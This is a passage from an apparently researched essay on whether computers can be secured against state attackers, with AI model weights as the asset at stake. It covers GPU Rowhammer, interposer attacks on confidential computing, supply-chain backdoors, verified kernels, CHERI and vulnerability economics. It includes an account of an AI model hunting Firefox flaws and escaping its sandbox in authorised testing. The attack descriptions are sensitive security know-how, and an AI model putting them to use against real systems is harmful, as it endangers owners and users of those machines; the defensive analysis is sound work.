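Spectre lets an attacker read data, and another hardware weakness, *Rowhammer*, lets an attacker change it. Computer memory stores each binary digit, or bit, as a charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Opening a row drains a little charge from the rows beside it. The memory restores the charge in every row many times a second, but a program that opens the same row thousands of times in between can flip a bit in an adjacent row. The program reads only memory that it is allowed to read, so it breaks no software rule. Rowhammer makes Dullien's attacker, who could flip one bit in a running server, more plausible.

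Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, extended the Rowhammer attack to discrete graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. They flipped eight bits in total on an NVIDIA A6000. A single flip in the top bit of a weight's exponent, the group of bits that sets its scale, cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to under 0.1%. In the common 16-bit format, changing that bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Flips in less important bits had almost no effect.

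The attack needed a GPU that the attacker shared with the victim and that had error correction switched off. Error correction stores extra bits that let the memory repair a single flipped bit. Turning it on to stop the attack slowed AI programs by 3% to 10%, which seemed modest.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, stronger attack that flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, the records of which program may use which memory. This let an ordinary program read everything in the GPU's memory, including a language model's weights, and then take over the whole computer. Schneier, in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, describes two similar attacks that worked only with a certain setting off, the one that limits which parts of the computer's main memory a GPU can reach. GPUBreach worked even with that setting on. It still assumed that error correction was off, but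 two cloud providers were renting out GPUs with error correction off by default.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, removed that condition too. They found a way to hammer the important rows much harder, and got between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte across four kinds of GPU, compared with 16 in the first attack. Error correction, which NVIDIA had recommended as the main defence, can repair one wrong bit in a 16-byte block on these chips and detect two. With so many flips, some blocks had two or three wrong bits. On an A6000 with error correction on, these errors crashed the GPU about once an hour. The GPU also kept running for about a hundredth of a second after detecting a double error, which was long enough for the attacker to use the corrupted data and gain higher privileges.

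These are workstation GPUs. The largest AI clusters use GPUs whose memory is stacked in layers, and the GPUBreach paper notes that nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on those GPUs. That may change, because laboratory tests have flipped bits in an older generation of stacked memory by opening a row about 20,000 times.

### Attacks on confidential computing

Rowhammer and Spectre threaten people who share a machine with strangers. A customer who rents a machine also has to worry about its owner. *Confidential computing* is a set of processor features meant to keep the customer's data secret even from that owner. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory. It also signs an *attestation*, a report of what software it is running, which the customer can check before sending anything secret. If this worked perfectly, an AI company could run its model in someone else's data centre without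 risking theft of the weights.

In 2025 three attacks broke processors' protections for data in memory with an *interposer*, a small circuit board that the attacker fits between the processor and a memory module. All three required physical access to the server, but not much money. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built one of them, Battering RAM, for under 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. Its interposer passes data along normally until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls. According to The Hacker News (2025), Battering RAM broke Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory, the older of the two types in common use.

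WireTap and TEE.fail only read the traffic to and from memory, without altering it. The chipmakers' memory encryption turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text every time, so an attacker who sees enough traffic can build a dictionary to decode it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the cost of the WireTap equipment at under $1,000 in second-hand parts, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that within 45 minutes the researchers had extracted the key that signs attestations. TEE.fail did the same at a similar cost on DDR5, the newer memory, and so defeated the latest Intel and AMD protections. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that the stolen keys also compromised NVIDIA's equivalent protection for GPUs. Anyone holding the keys could run an AI workload with no protection while the customer's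 checks still passed.

The makers did not dispute the results. Intel (2025) replied that its products are not meant to stop physical attacks of this type, and SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix for TEE.fail. That position is consistent, but it takes away much of the product's appeal, because customers are not supposed to have to trust the cloud provider, whose staff have physical access to the server.

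De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a better interposer for $159 in parts. It runs at the full speed of DDR5 and makes chosen writes to memory disappear, so the processor later reads the old data, which still decrypts properly. The processor cannot detect this because these products do not check that memory is *fresh*, meaning that it holds the latest version. On Intel's TDX, the researchers could switch a customer's protected machine into a debugging mode and read its memory. They could also make a machine with a backdoor pass as a trusted one. The effects on AMD's product were more limited. Both makers again said the attack fell outside their threat models, and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* adds that no simple software patch is feasible.

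Other attacks that year needed only control of the host's software, not physical access. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes one that abuses an undocumented setting in AMD processors to run code inside a protected machine. A second, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, skips a start-up step that should have locked the routes to memory. Both attacks exploited ordinary design mistakes, and AMD issued updates to correct them after the chips were sold.

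Attestation could also fail even if every chip worked, because an attacker can silently divert a customer's connection to a different machine after the customer has checked a genuine one. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the check to the connection, and none prevented this.

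### Compilers, factories and volunteers

All of these attackers start from a machine that its makers built honestly. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, asked what happens when someone has tampered with the tools used to build software. People can read a program's source code, but hardly anyone reads the machine instructions that the compiler makes from it. Thompson described a compiler altered in two ways. When it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password. When it compiles a new version of itself, it adds both alterations to that version. The attacker can then remove the alterations from the source code, so anyone who reads the source of either program will find nothing wrong, but every new compiler built with the altered one will still contain them. Thompson concluded that you cannot trust code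 you did not wholly write yourself, and added that the same trick could be hidden at lower levels, even in the hardware.

David A. Wheeler set out a practical answer, *diverse double-compiling*, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. The tester first compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler. This produces a new compiler that should behave like the suspect one, although its instructions will differ. The tester then uses the new compiler to compile the same source again. If no one has tampered with either compiler, the output should match the suspect compiler's own file bit for bit, because the same source has gone through two compilers that behave identically. If Thompson's trick is present, the files will differ, unless the second compiler contains a matching trick. The method needs compilers that always give the same output for the same input. It also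 shows only that the file matches its source, so someone still has to read the source. Even so, it replaces the apparently hopeless task of writing everything yourself with the task of finding two compilers that the same attacker has not corrupted.

Checking a finished chip against its design is harder than comparing two files, because it means examining billions of parts, usually by destroying the chip layer by layer. A *hardware Trojan* is a malicious circuit added during design or manufacture. In 2016 Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan built one into a real processor as a single tiny component. It gathers a little charge each time a nearby wire switches, and an unusual sequence of instructions fills it, giving the attacker's program full control. Normal tests would be very unlikely to trigger it.

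It is hard to say how often hardware Trojans are planted outside the laboratory. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had planted spying chips on server boards made by Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced such a board. The absence of confirmed cases is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a good Trojan would leave few signs. However, a state with easier ways to break into a computer has little reason to use one.

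The XZ Utils backdoor was a supply-chain attack on a free compression program that many Linux systems include and that one overworked volunteer maintained. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years and gained the right to publish releases. In early 2024 that person released versions with a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected servers through their remote login service. Part of the backdoor was in files that looked like test data, and the script that activated it was only in the packaged release, not in the public source code.

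In March 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than they should, and traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but few machines in ordinary use. Freund found it through a timing effect, the same sort of clue that attackers use, and a more careful programmer might have avoided causing a noticeable delay. Public source code helped him investigate, but it had not stopped someone from inserting the backdoor.

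### Rebuild the hardware, or guard it

Open Philanthropy recorded in 2015 that some researchers did not share Eckersley's view that the hardware must be rebuilt. Eckersley knew of no credible plan even to make secure baseband chips, let alone ones whose security users could verify. He also expected AI to end up on insecure machines, because AI researchers gain more from being first than from security engineering. He proposed predicting which hardware the most important AI systems would run on, and redesigning that hardware and its operating system in time. The recent attacks on GPUs suggest that he was right to worry.

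Defenders can reply that an owner doesn't need perfect hardware. Spectre and Rowhammer attacks usually start with a program that the attacker runs on the machine, although Lin and colleagues mention in *GPUHammer* that other researchers have carried out Rowhammer over a network. Interposers require someone to open the machine. An owner who runs only trusted programs in a guarded building avoids most of these attacks, and doesn't need confidential computing because the data doesn't have to be hidden from another owner. This reply is strong for a company with its own cluster but much weaker for one that rents. Custody also begins only on delivery, and De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that someone could plant an interposer in transit, or that a government could compel access later.

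Shielding a room against radio and sound, and smoothing the power supply, makes physical leaks harder to pick up. These measures can't hide how long a service takes to answer its own users, so it still has to respond on a fixed schedule, as Lampson proposed. An owner can also run the same computation on chips from two makers and compare the answers, much as Wheeler does with compilers. This catches a Trojan that alters results, at about twice the cost, but not one that leaks secrets. It makes leaks more likely, because two makers' chips handle the secret. Open chip designs let outsiders look for mistakes, and new processors such as CHERI can stop many memory errors in hardware, but the buyer still has to trust the factory to build the published design.

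Accepting slower or more expensive chips would do more than any of these against side channels and Rowhammer. Physics guarantees that computing takes time and energy and that neighbouring charges disturb one another, but it doesn't dictate how much of this an attacker can use. Processors guess ahead because customers pay for speed. Memory makers packed cells more tightly, and the number of row openings needed to flip a bit fell from about 139,000 in an older type of memory to 4,800 in a newer one. Intel's first version of SGX checked that memory was fresh, but only for a small protected area, and Intel dropped the check so that it could protect the much larger memories that cloud customers wanted. An owner who cared enough could reverse all three choices, though probably not by buying standard parts.

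Slower chips do not protect against dishonest suppliers. No company, and perhaps no country, makes every part and program in a modern computer, so its owner can make betrayal harder by checking some suppliers against others but will still have to trust some of them. A state that can plant or recruit someone at one of those suppliers may not need to find a flaw in the computer.

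## The case that secure systems can be built

Engineers have built a few systems that skilled attackers failed to break, even with the source code. These are the best evidence that insecurity comes from choices about money, speed and convenience rather than from the nature of computing. But most are small systems or small parts of large ones, so the strength of this evidence depends on how far their methods can be extended.

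### A kernel with a proof

The *kernel* is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a flaw in it can undermine everything else on the machine. seL4 is a *microkernel*, a kernel that does only the few jobs that need this control, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs. Device drivers run as ordinary programs with limited powers.

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the kernel's code does what its specification says, and believed that nobody had done this before for a complete general-purpose kernel. They described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification states what each request to the kernel should do, an executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is the program itself. The team proved that each level *refines* the one above it, meaning that it never does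 anything the level above does not allow. If *B*(*X*) is the set of behaviours possible at level *X*, then

*B*(C code) ⊆ *B*(executable specification) ⊆ *B*(abstract specification).

To prove a refinement, they paired states of the lower level with states of the upper one. They showed that whenever the lower level can move from a state *s* to a state *s′*, the upper level can move from the partner of *s* to a partner of *s′*. A kernel that starts in a paired state can therefore never do anything the specification rules out. The proof places no limits on what programs calling the kernel can do, so it covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones.

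If the proof's assumptions are true, it follows that the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, and that no overflow like the one in the web server can subvert it. In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, the hardware, cache management, 600 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. The proof covered only machines with a single processor.

The team has since removed some of these assumptions. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a proof that the kernel's machine instructions match its C code, and others that it enforces rules about who may change or read what. According to the blog microkerneldude, the first proof removes the need to trust the C compiler, even if someone has tampered with it. It therefore protects this one program against the kind of doctored compiler Thompson described.

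The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and its proof has 200,000. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20, including 9 spent on tools and methods that later projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues estimated in 2009 that a second kernel of this kind would take 8 person-years in all, roughly twice the effort of building one without a proof. seL4 was only slightly slower than a similar kernel that used hand-written assembly code, taking 224 processor cycles to send a message rather than 206, although the team had not yet verified the code that reached this speed.

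People using the kernel, a program of under 9,000 lines, had found 16 defects before the proof of its C code began in earnest. The proof then exposed another 144 that ordinary testing had missed. Most were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many of these could have crashed the kernel or created a vulnerability.

The proof guarantees only that the code matches its specification, so any bugs in the specification will also be in the code. Klein and colleagues accept this, but point out that the specification is a third as long as the code and much simpler to reason about. A kernel's specification is also closer to what people want than most programs' specifications are, because people mainly want a kernel to keep other programs apart.

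Changing a verified program can also take a lot of work. Adding one simple request to seL4 took a day of programming and less than a week of proof, but a batch of larger features took one and a half to two person-years of new proof. A company that ships new features every week could not easily work this way.

More seriously, the proof does not cover timing leaks such as Spectre. This gap hardly matters if the kernel's job is to keep an aircraft flying, but it matters a lot if the machine holds the keys to a valuable model.

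### The helicopter

A kernel does nothing useful by itself, so the US defence research agency DARPA paid for a test of whether seL4 could protect a whole vehicle. The programme, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), hired professional attackers as a "red team". Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers first developed their tools on a small quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

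Both aircraft were easy targets at first. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that the red team got into the quadcopter through its camera, overwrote the encryption keys for its link to the ground, and flew it back to their own base. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that the red team also broke into the original Little Bird in 2013 and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

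Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer, which communicates with the ground and passes commands to a separate flight computer. They first put all of its existing software in a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer, on top of seL4. This added no security by itself, but it let them split the software across several virtual machines that could exchange only certain messages. Finally, they rewrote the most important parts, including communications and cryptography, as small separate programs in a language that prevents many common errors. The camera kept its ordinary Linux system, which the engineers expected to have vulnerabilities.

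In the final test the red team had all the code and documentation. The organisers also gave them full control of the camera's virtual machine, as if they had already broken into it. In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission in Arizona while under attack from rogue camera software and from a virus on a maintenance worker's USB stick. The attackers compromised some of its subsystems but could not make the flight unsafe. DARPA had enough confidence in the software to put two test pilots on board.

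The engineers did not have to find every flaw, or even most of them. In an ordinary system, an attacker who controls one program can often use it to reach the rest. Here the attacker could send bad data to the program that managed the mission, but could not read the encryption keys or send commands to the flight computer.

Most of the helicopter's software in the trial had no proof. Klein and colleagues say that the method suits systems whose layout alone enforces the desired property, perhaps with a few small trusted programs. They expect it to help less if the layout changes while the system runs, or if security depends on large trusted programs. Isolation also doesn't protect against harmful messages that the system permits, and *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes an attack model that threatens the HACMS approach when a drone relies on it alone. One red team's failure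 to break in is weaker evidence than a proof. Air & Space Forces Magazine called the rebuilt quadcopter "unhackable" after hackers at the DEF CON conference failed to break it, a much stronger claim than a failed attempt can support.

Adoption has been slow. Collins Aerospace (2025), whose engineers worked on HACMS, reported only an initial integration of seL4 into its mission software under a later programme.

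### Removing a whole class of flaws

Most programmers will never write a proof, but they can choose tools that make certain mistakes impossible or harmless. A program is *memory safe* if it can only use memory in the ways its language permits. For example, it cannot write past the end of the space reserved for a visitor's name, or keep using memory after releasing it for other uses. C and C++ rely on the programmer to avoid these mistakes. Rust, a newer language that is about as fast, rejects most programs that could make them and checks others as they run.

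Google has been writing more and more of Android's new code in Rust. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 (The Hacker News, 2025), so their share didn't shrink merely because other kinds of flaw became more common.

Vander Stoep also reports that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. In about 5 million lines of Rust, Google had found one potential vulnerability, or 0.2 per million, and fixed it before release. The Rust rate is uncertain because it rests on a single case. If such flaws turn up at random, the top of its 95% confidence interval is about 1.1 per million lines, which is still some 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. The Rust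 code is newer, though, so people have had less time to find its flaws, and the real difference may be smaller.

The one near-miss was an overflow in code marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the compiler cannot check. About 4% of Android's Rust code is marked this way. Android's memory allocator leaves guarded gaps around large blocks of memory, so the overflow would have caused a crash rather than a break-in.

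Using Rust, a safer language than C++, does not seem to have slowed Google's programmers. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and engineers had to withdraw medium and large ones about a quarter as often. The programmers who chose Rust may have differed from the others, but the two groups overlapped considerably.

Google (2024) argued that writing only new code safely prevents most vulnerabilities, even if most of the world's code is old and never rewritten. People find and fix vulnerabilities over time, so the number left in old code falls with a half-life. With a half-life of *h* years, the fraction that remains after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/*h*). If *h* were three years, code left alone for nine years apart from these fixes would have an eighth of its original flaws. Most vulnerabilities are therefore in new or recently changed code.

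This reply is good but incomplete, because the half-life depends on how hard people look and what tools they have. A better tool can find flaws that everyone had missed. In 2026 AI models found vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that were 15 and 20 years old. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) describes a critical overflow in an Android C++ file from 2017, though the flaw itself may be more recent. The article also reports that 43.6% of active Android devices run versions too old to receive the fix.

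Memory safety also does not help with the other four-fifths of Android's vulnerabilities. For example, a picture-cropping tool that leaves the cropped-out part of the image in the file would still do so if it were written in Rust.

### Chips that check every address

CHERI, a processor design developed over fifteen years at the University of Cambridge and elsewhere, addresses the problem of old code more directly. In an ordinary processor, a *pointer* is just a number that identifies a location in memory, and a program can turn any number into a pointer. CHERI replaces pointers with *capabilities*, which also record where the permitted memory begins and ends and whether the program may read it, write to it or run it. The processor checks these limits every time the program uses a capability, and the program can't forge a capability out of ordinary data.

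On a CHERI processor, the web server's routine would hold a capability for exactly 64 bytes, and the processor would block any attempt to write a 65th. Even if an attacker managed to overwrite the return address, the processor would not treat the new bytes as a valid address to jump to. The attack would fail even if the programmer had left out the bounds check, although the server might stop running. The same mechanism can divide a program into many compartments, so that an attacker who breaks into one gains access to little else. Old C and C++ programs need some changes, but researchers have already moved millions of lines to CHERI.

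The technology works, but few people can buy it. The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) found most adoption still in evaluation, prototypes and early pilots. It lists obstacles including a shortage of production chips, incomplete standards and limited commercial demand. The CHERI Research Centre at Cambridge runs its website on a prototype desktop processor, and says work to standardise CHERI for the open RISC-V family of processors is still under way.

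The first chips to use a small version of the design are microcontrollers, which run simple devices. CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), by a co-founder of their maker, SCI Semiconductor, gives their top speed as 250 MHz, less than a tenth of a laptop's. The company said in Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026) that it had orders worth over £2 million and government contracts worth £7.7 million. These are tiny sums for the chip industry. OpenTitan (2026), an open-source project whose security chips already ship in Chromebooks, plans to offer CHERI as an option in its next chip.

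The extra chip area that CHERI needs looks acceptable. Orensanz Martinez (2026) reported that a small processor core takes up 42% more area with conventional memory protection and 57% more with CHERI than with neither. A designer who already wanted conventional protection would need about 11% more area to use CHERI instead. But CHERI does not stop design errors or close timing channels by itself, and these figures are for a microcontroller, which is very different from the GPUs that run AI models.

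### Firefox's frozen prototypes

Programmers can sometimes block a type of attack with a change that takes much less work. Firefox runs the code of websites in a *sandbox*, a process with few privileges, and leaves sensitive operations to a privileged parent process. Parts of the parent process are written in JavaScript, where many objects inherit their behaviour from a shared object called a *prototype*. Security researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by altering prototypes in the parent process, which changed the behaviour of every object that inherited from them.

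Mozilla, which makes Firefox, froze the prototypes by default so that nothing could alter them, instead of fixing these flaws one at a time. In 2026 it used Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic, to look for vulnerabilities, and the model found 271 that Mozilla fixed in a single release. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that logs of the search also showed many attempts to escape through the prototypes. The frozen prototypes blocked every attempt, according to Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*.

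This is useful evidence because the model was a skilled attacker. The same hunt found flaws that years of automated testing had missed, so the model did not fail along this route for lack of skill. Freezing the prototypes removed one class of attack, but the model escaped the sandbox by other routes. One escape went through RLBox, which isolates outside code within a Firefox process, by using a gap in the checks on values that cross from the untrusted side to the trusted side.

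### Bugs at the edge of a proof

Verified systems have the same weakness at their boundaries. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems for coordinating groups of servers, whose developers had proved them correct. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

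The researchers found no bugs in the protocols that the makers had verified, which are the hardest part of such systems to get right. The proofs therefore worked as intended, and the remaining bugs were concentrated in a small part of the code, where testers could look for them. That is a big improvement for a defender with a limited budget. It does not help an owner who assumes that a proof of one part covers the whole system, because an attacker needs only one of the remaining bugs.

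### Proofs written by AI

The main objection to formal verification has always been its cost, which AI systems may soon reduce by writing the proofs. A proof checker accepts only valid steps, so whoever writes a proof doesn't have to be honest or even competent. An AI that makes frequent mistakes can keep trying until the checker accepts its proof.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically, but on only 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust, and 27% in Lean, which requires more explicit proofs. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best score had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Most of these programs were short, and a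 kernel is harder because its parts depend on one another.

Larger examples followed. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, used Claude to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, with a machine-checked proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. Kiran Gopinathan then ran many automated tests on the new program. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find an overflow in Lean's own runtime, whose correctness had been assumed in the proof, and a way to crash an unverified part of the program. Fonseca and colleagues had found the same pattern nine years earlier.

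The seL4 project's records suggest how much labour AI could save. The abstract specification took about 4 person-months, and the proof took 20 person-years. In the first stage of the proof, 80% of the effort went into *invariants*, facts that stay true whatever the kernel does. AI could take over the kind of work involved in finding and proving these. If AI did all of the proving, people would still have to write and understand the specification. They might understand it less well, because doing the proof by hand led the seL4 team to correct many mistakes in their own design.

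### Provably safe systems

In *Provably safe systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) propose taking this much further. AI would write important software together with proofs that the software meets human requirements, and computers would refuse to run any program without such a proof. Special hardware would enforce the rule and erase its secret keys if anyone tampered with it. The proposal is appealing because even a vastly more intelligent attacker cannot do what is mathematically impossible. Szabo had the same hope when he compared computers with ciphers.

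Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replied that proofs are about symbols, so guarantees about the world also need an accurate description of the physical things involved. He accepts that people can verify programs. But a proof about a chip's design doesn't show that the installed chip matches the design or that no one has altered it since, so anyone relying on the proof would have to inspect the hardware and keep inspecting it.

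Both sides are partly right about computers. Dickson's objection only slightly weakens the proposal's account of software, and verified software would deprive remote attackers of most of their usual methods. The objection is stronger against the hardware that is supposed to enforce the rule. Rowhammer changes memory that a correct program never touched, and an interposer sits between two chips that may each match their design exactly. Tegmark and Omohundro could add neighbouring memory cells and tamper sensors to their model, but this would protect only against the physical effects that somebody had thought of.

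### Why people buy insecure products

Few companies use safer methods, although some of these methods save time, partly because buyers cannot tell which products are secure. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using second-hand cars, and Anderson and others have applied it to computer security.

Suppose half of all routers are secure, and that a secure router costs $90 to make and is worth $100 to a buyer, while an insecure one costs $50 and is worth $60. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, $80. Makers of secure routers would lose $10 on each sale, so they leave the market. Buyers then expect every router to be insecure and pay at most $60, though they would have paid $95 for a secure one if they could have recognised it.

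This explains how a sound technology like CHERI can have so little commercial demand. It also suggests remedies. The European standards body ETSI is working with the CHERI Research Centre's help on definitions and assurance levels for memory safety that buyers can write into contracts. Brian Honan, a security consultant, told Help Net Security that security chiefs' main leverage over careless vendors is their budget, and that they should make security a condition of purchase.

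The owners of the largest AI clusters have this problem in a milder form. They have experts who can tell good security from bad, and they buy enough chips that manufacturers listen to them. But they also compete to be first, as Eckersley pointed out, so a secure processor that arrives two years late may be worth little to them.

### How large a system the case covers

The strong form of the case, in which a proof rules out whole classes of attack, holds for programs of about 10,000 lines, but the Linux kernel has about 40 million. Klein and colleagues predicted that a second microkernel would need about 6 person-years of proof for 8,700 lines. At that rate, verifying the Linux kernel would take about 28,000 person-years. The true figure would probably be higher, because every new feature has to preserve the invariants of the others. AI may change this estimate, but a large system also needs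 a large specification, which somebody has to get right.

HACMS showed that a small verified core can protect a much larger system if the designers can keep the unverified parts away from whatever needs protecting. This worked on the helicopter because the camera's software didn't need access to the flight controls. It is harder in an AI cluster, where the processors that run a model need its weights, so the weights pass through a great deal of unverified software. The designers could still put a small verified program at each exit from the cluster to limit what leaves, and treat everything inside as untrusted, like the camera's software.

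Engineers can currently build a secure system if it is small and has a fixed layout, its security policy is mainly about keeping parts separate, and its owner can keep attackers away from the hardware. Flight computers, devices that store encryption keys, and gateways at the edge of a network fit this description. In larger systems, engineers can make flaws much rarer and limit what an attacker gains from each one, but they have not yet shown that this would keep a determined state out of a whole computing cluster.

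## Whether finding and fixing flaws uses them up

Defenders of any large system spend much of their effort finding and fixing flaws. How much safer this makes the system depends on how many flaws are left. Dan Geer, quoted by Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, described two possibilities. If vulnerabilities are *sparse*, each fix noticeably reduces what attackers can use. If they are *dense*, so many remain that fixing one more is "essentially irrelevant to security".

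People who call computer insecurity unavoidable tend to think flaws are dense, while those who expect defenders to win tend to think they are sparse. For a long time neither side had much evidence, because only skilled people could find subtle flaws, and they worked slowly. In 2026 AI models searched several widely used programs for flaws far faster than people could, which makes a better test possible.

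### One attacker against five hundred testers

In 2001 Ross Anderson, who wrote *Security Engineering*, used the example of one attacker facing a large testing team to show how a defender can work much harder and still lose.

Suppose a program has 20,000 flaws, each so obscure that one person would need 10 million hours on average to find that particular one. An attacker who works 2,000 hours a year can expect to find

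20,000 × 2,000 / 10,000,000 = 4

flaws in a year. The defender employs 500 testers who work the same hours, a million hours in all. The chance that they miss any particular flaw is e^(−1,000,000/10,000,000) = e^(−0.1), or about 90%. They find about 1,900 flaws, nearly 500 times as many as the attacker does, but on average they miss 3.6 of the attacker's four. The attacker has about a 97% chance of ending the year with at least one flaw that the testers don't know about.

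Now suppose the program has only 20 flaws, and each takes 10,000 hours to find. The attacker again finds about four in a year. But the testers almost certainly find all 20, and once they fix them, the attacker has none left to exploit. Since the attacker finds as many in both cases, the number of flaws that one person or a small team finds in a year doesn't show whether flaws are dense or sparse.

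Automation can change the outcome even if it helps both sides equally. Suppose the attacker and the testers both search the program with 20,000 flaws a hundred times faster. The attacker now finds about 400 flaws a year, but the chance that the testers miss any particular one falls to e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. The attacker therefore has about a 2% chance of holding a flaw that the testers missed. Whether flaws are dense or sparse depends on how fast the testers search as well as on how many flaws the program has.

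This result assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find, that defenders fix every flaw they find, and that nobody adds new code. None of these assumptions is true in practice. Suppose that 200 of the flaws are a hundred times harder to find than the rest. The faster testers would still miss about 90% of those. A lone attacker would have about a 4% chance of finding any of them in a year, but a state that employed a hundred such attackers could expect to find four. Finding and fixing flaws can therefore protect a program against ordinary criminals well before it protects against a state.

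### What the older studies found

Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos summarise three older studies that reach different conclusions. In 2004 Eric Rescorla examined how quickly people discovered vulnerabilities in two web servers, Apache and Microsoft's IIS, and modelled the total found as growing roughly in a straight line. If people keep finding flaws at the same rate however many they have already fixed, the supply must be large compared with the number they fix. Rescorla concluded that finding and fixing vulnerabilities may not make software much more secure.

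Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied 15 releases of the operating system OpenBSD over 7.5 years. They found a statistically significant fall in the rate at which people reported "foundational" vulnerabilities, those already in the code when the study period began. The fall was slow, since the median foundational vulnerability survived for at least 2.6 years. If the number remaining halved every 2.6 years, about one in seven would be left after 7.5 years.

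These two results don't necessarily conflict. If programmers kept adding flaws in new code, people could report flaws in a program at a steady rate even while its old code improved. Ozment and Schechter's method is better for answering Geer's question because it separates old code from new.

In a 2017 study, the American research organisation RAND found that zero-days lasted 6.9 years on average. If they stopped working at a constant rate, about 13% would stop each year. Some presumably stop working because programmers happen to rewrite the code, so the chance that somebody else finds and reports the same flaw in a given year would be lower than 13%.

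How often two parties find the same flaw matters to governments that collect zero-days. If this is rare, a government can keep a flaw secret without leaving its own citizens much more exposed, and fixing the flaw would take little away from its rivals. If it is common, fixing flaws deprives rivals of ones they could have used. Researchers have disagreed about the rate for years, partly because it is hard to measure when attackers have no reason to announce that they have found a flaw someone else already knows about.

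The overlap between two searches can also help to estimate how many flaws exist, in the same way that ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking some and seeing how many they catch again. Suppose one team finds *a* flaws, a second team independently finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same. If all flaws are equally easy to find, the total is about

*N* ≈ *ab*/*m*.

If two teams each find 100 flaws and 50 match, there are probably about 200 in all. If only five match, there are about 2,000. The estimate is usually too low, because both teams find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones.

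### Firefox in 2026

Firefox is a useful test case because skilled people had searched it for flaws for years and Mozilla has published a lot of detail. Mozilla fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs in each month of 2025. It reports that the number rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, and then to 423 in April.

Most of the April increase came from AI. Claude Mythos Preview found the 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41 of April's bugs, and Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself. Roughly a third of those 111 also came from Mythos but were fixed in other releases, a third came from other AI models, and a third came from older techniques such as *fuzzing*, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to see what makes it crash. The older techniques and outside reports together produced nearly 80 fixes, about three times the usual monthly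 total in 2025, although some of the outsiders may have used AI too.

Three searches of Firefox by AI models show how the numbers changed over the year:

| Time | Model | New flaws | Of these, high severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 14 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 271 | 180 |
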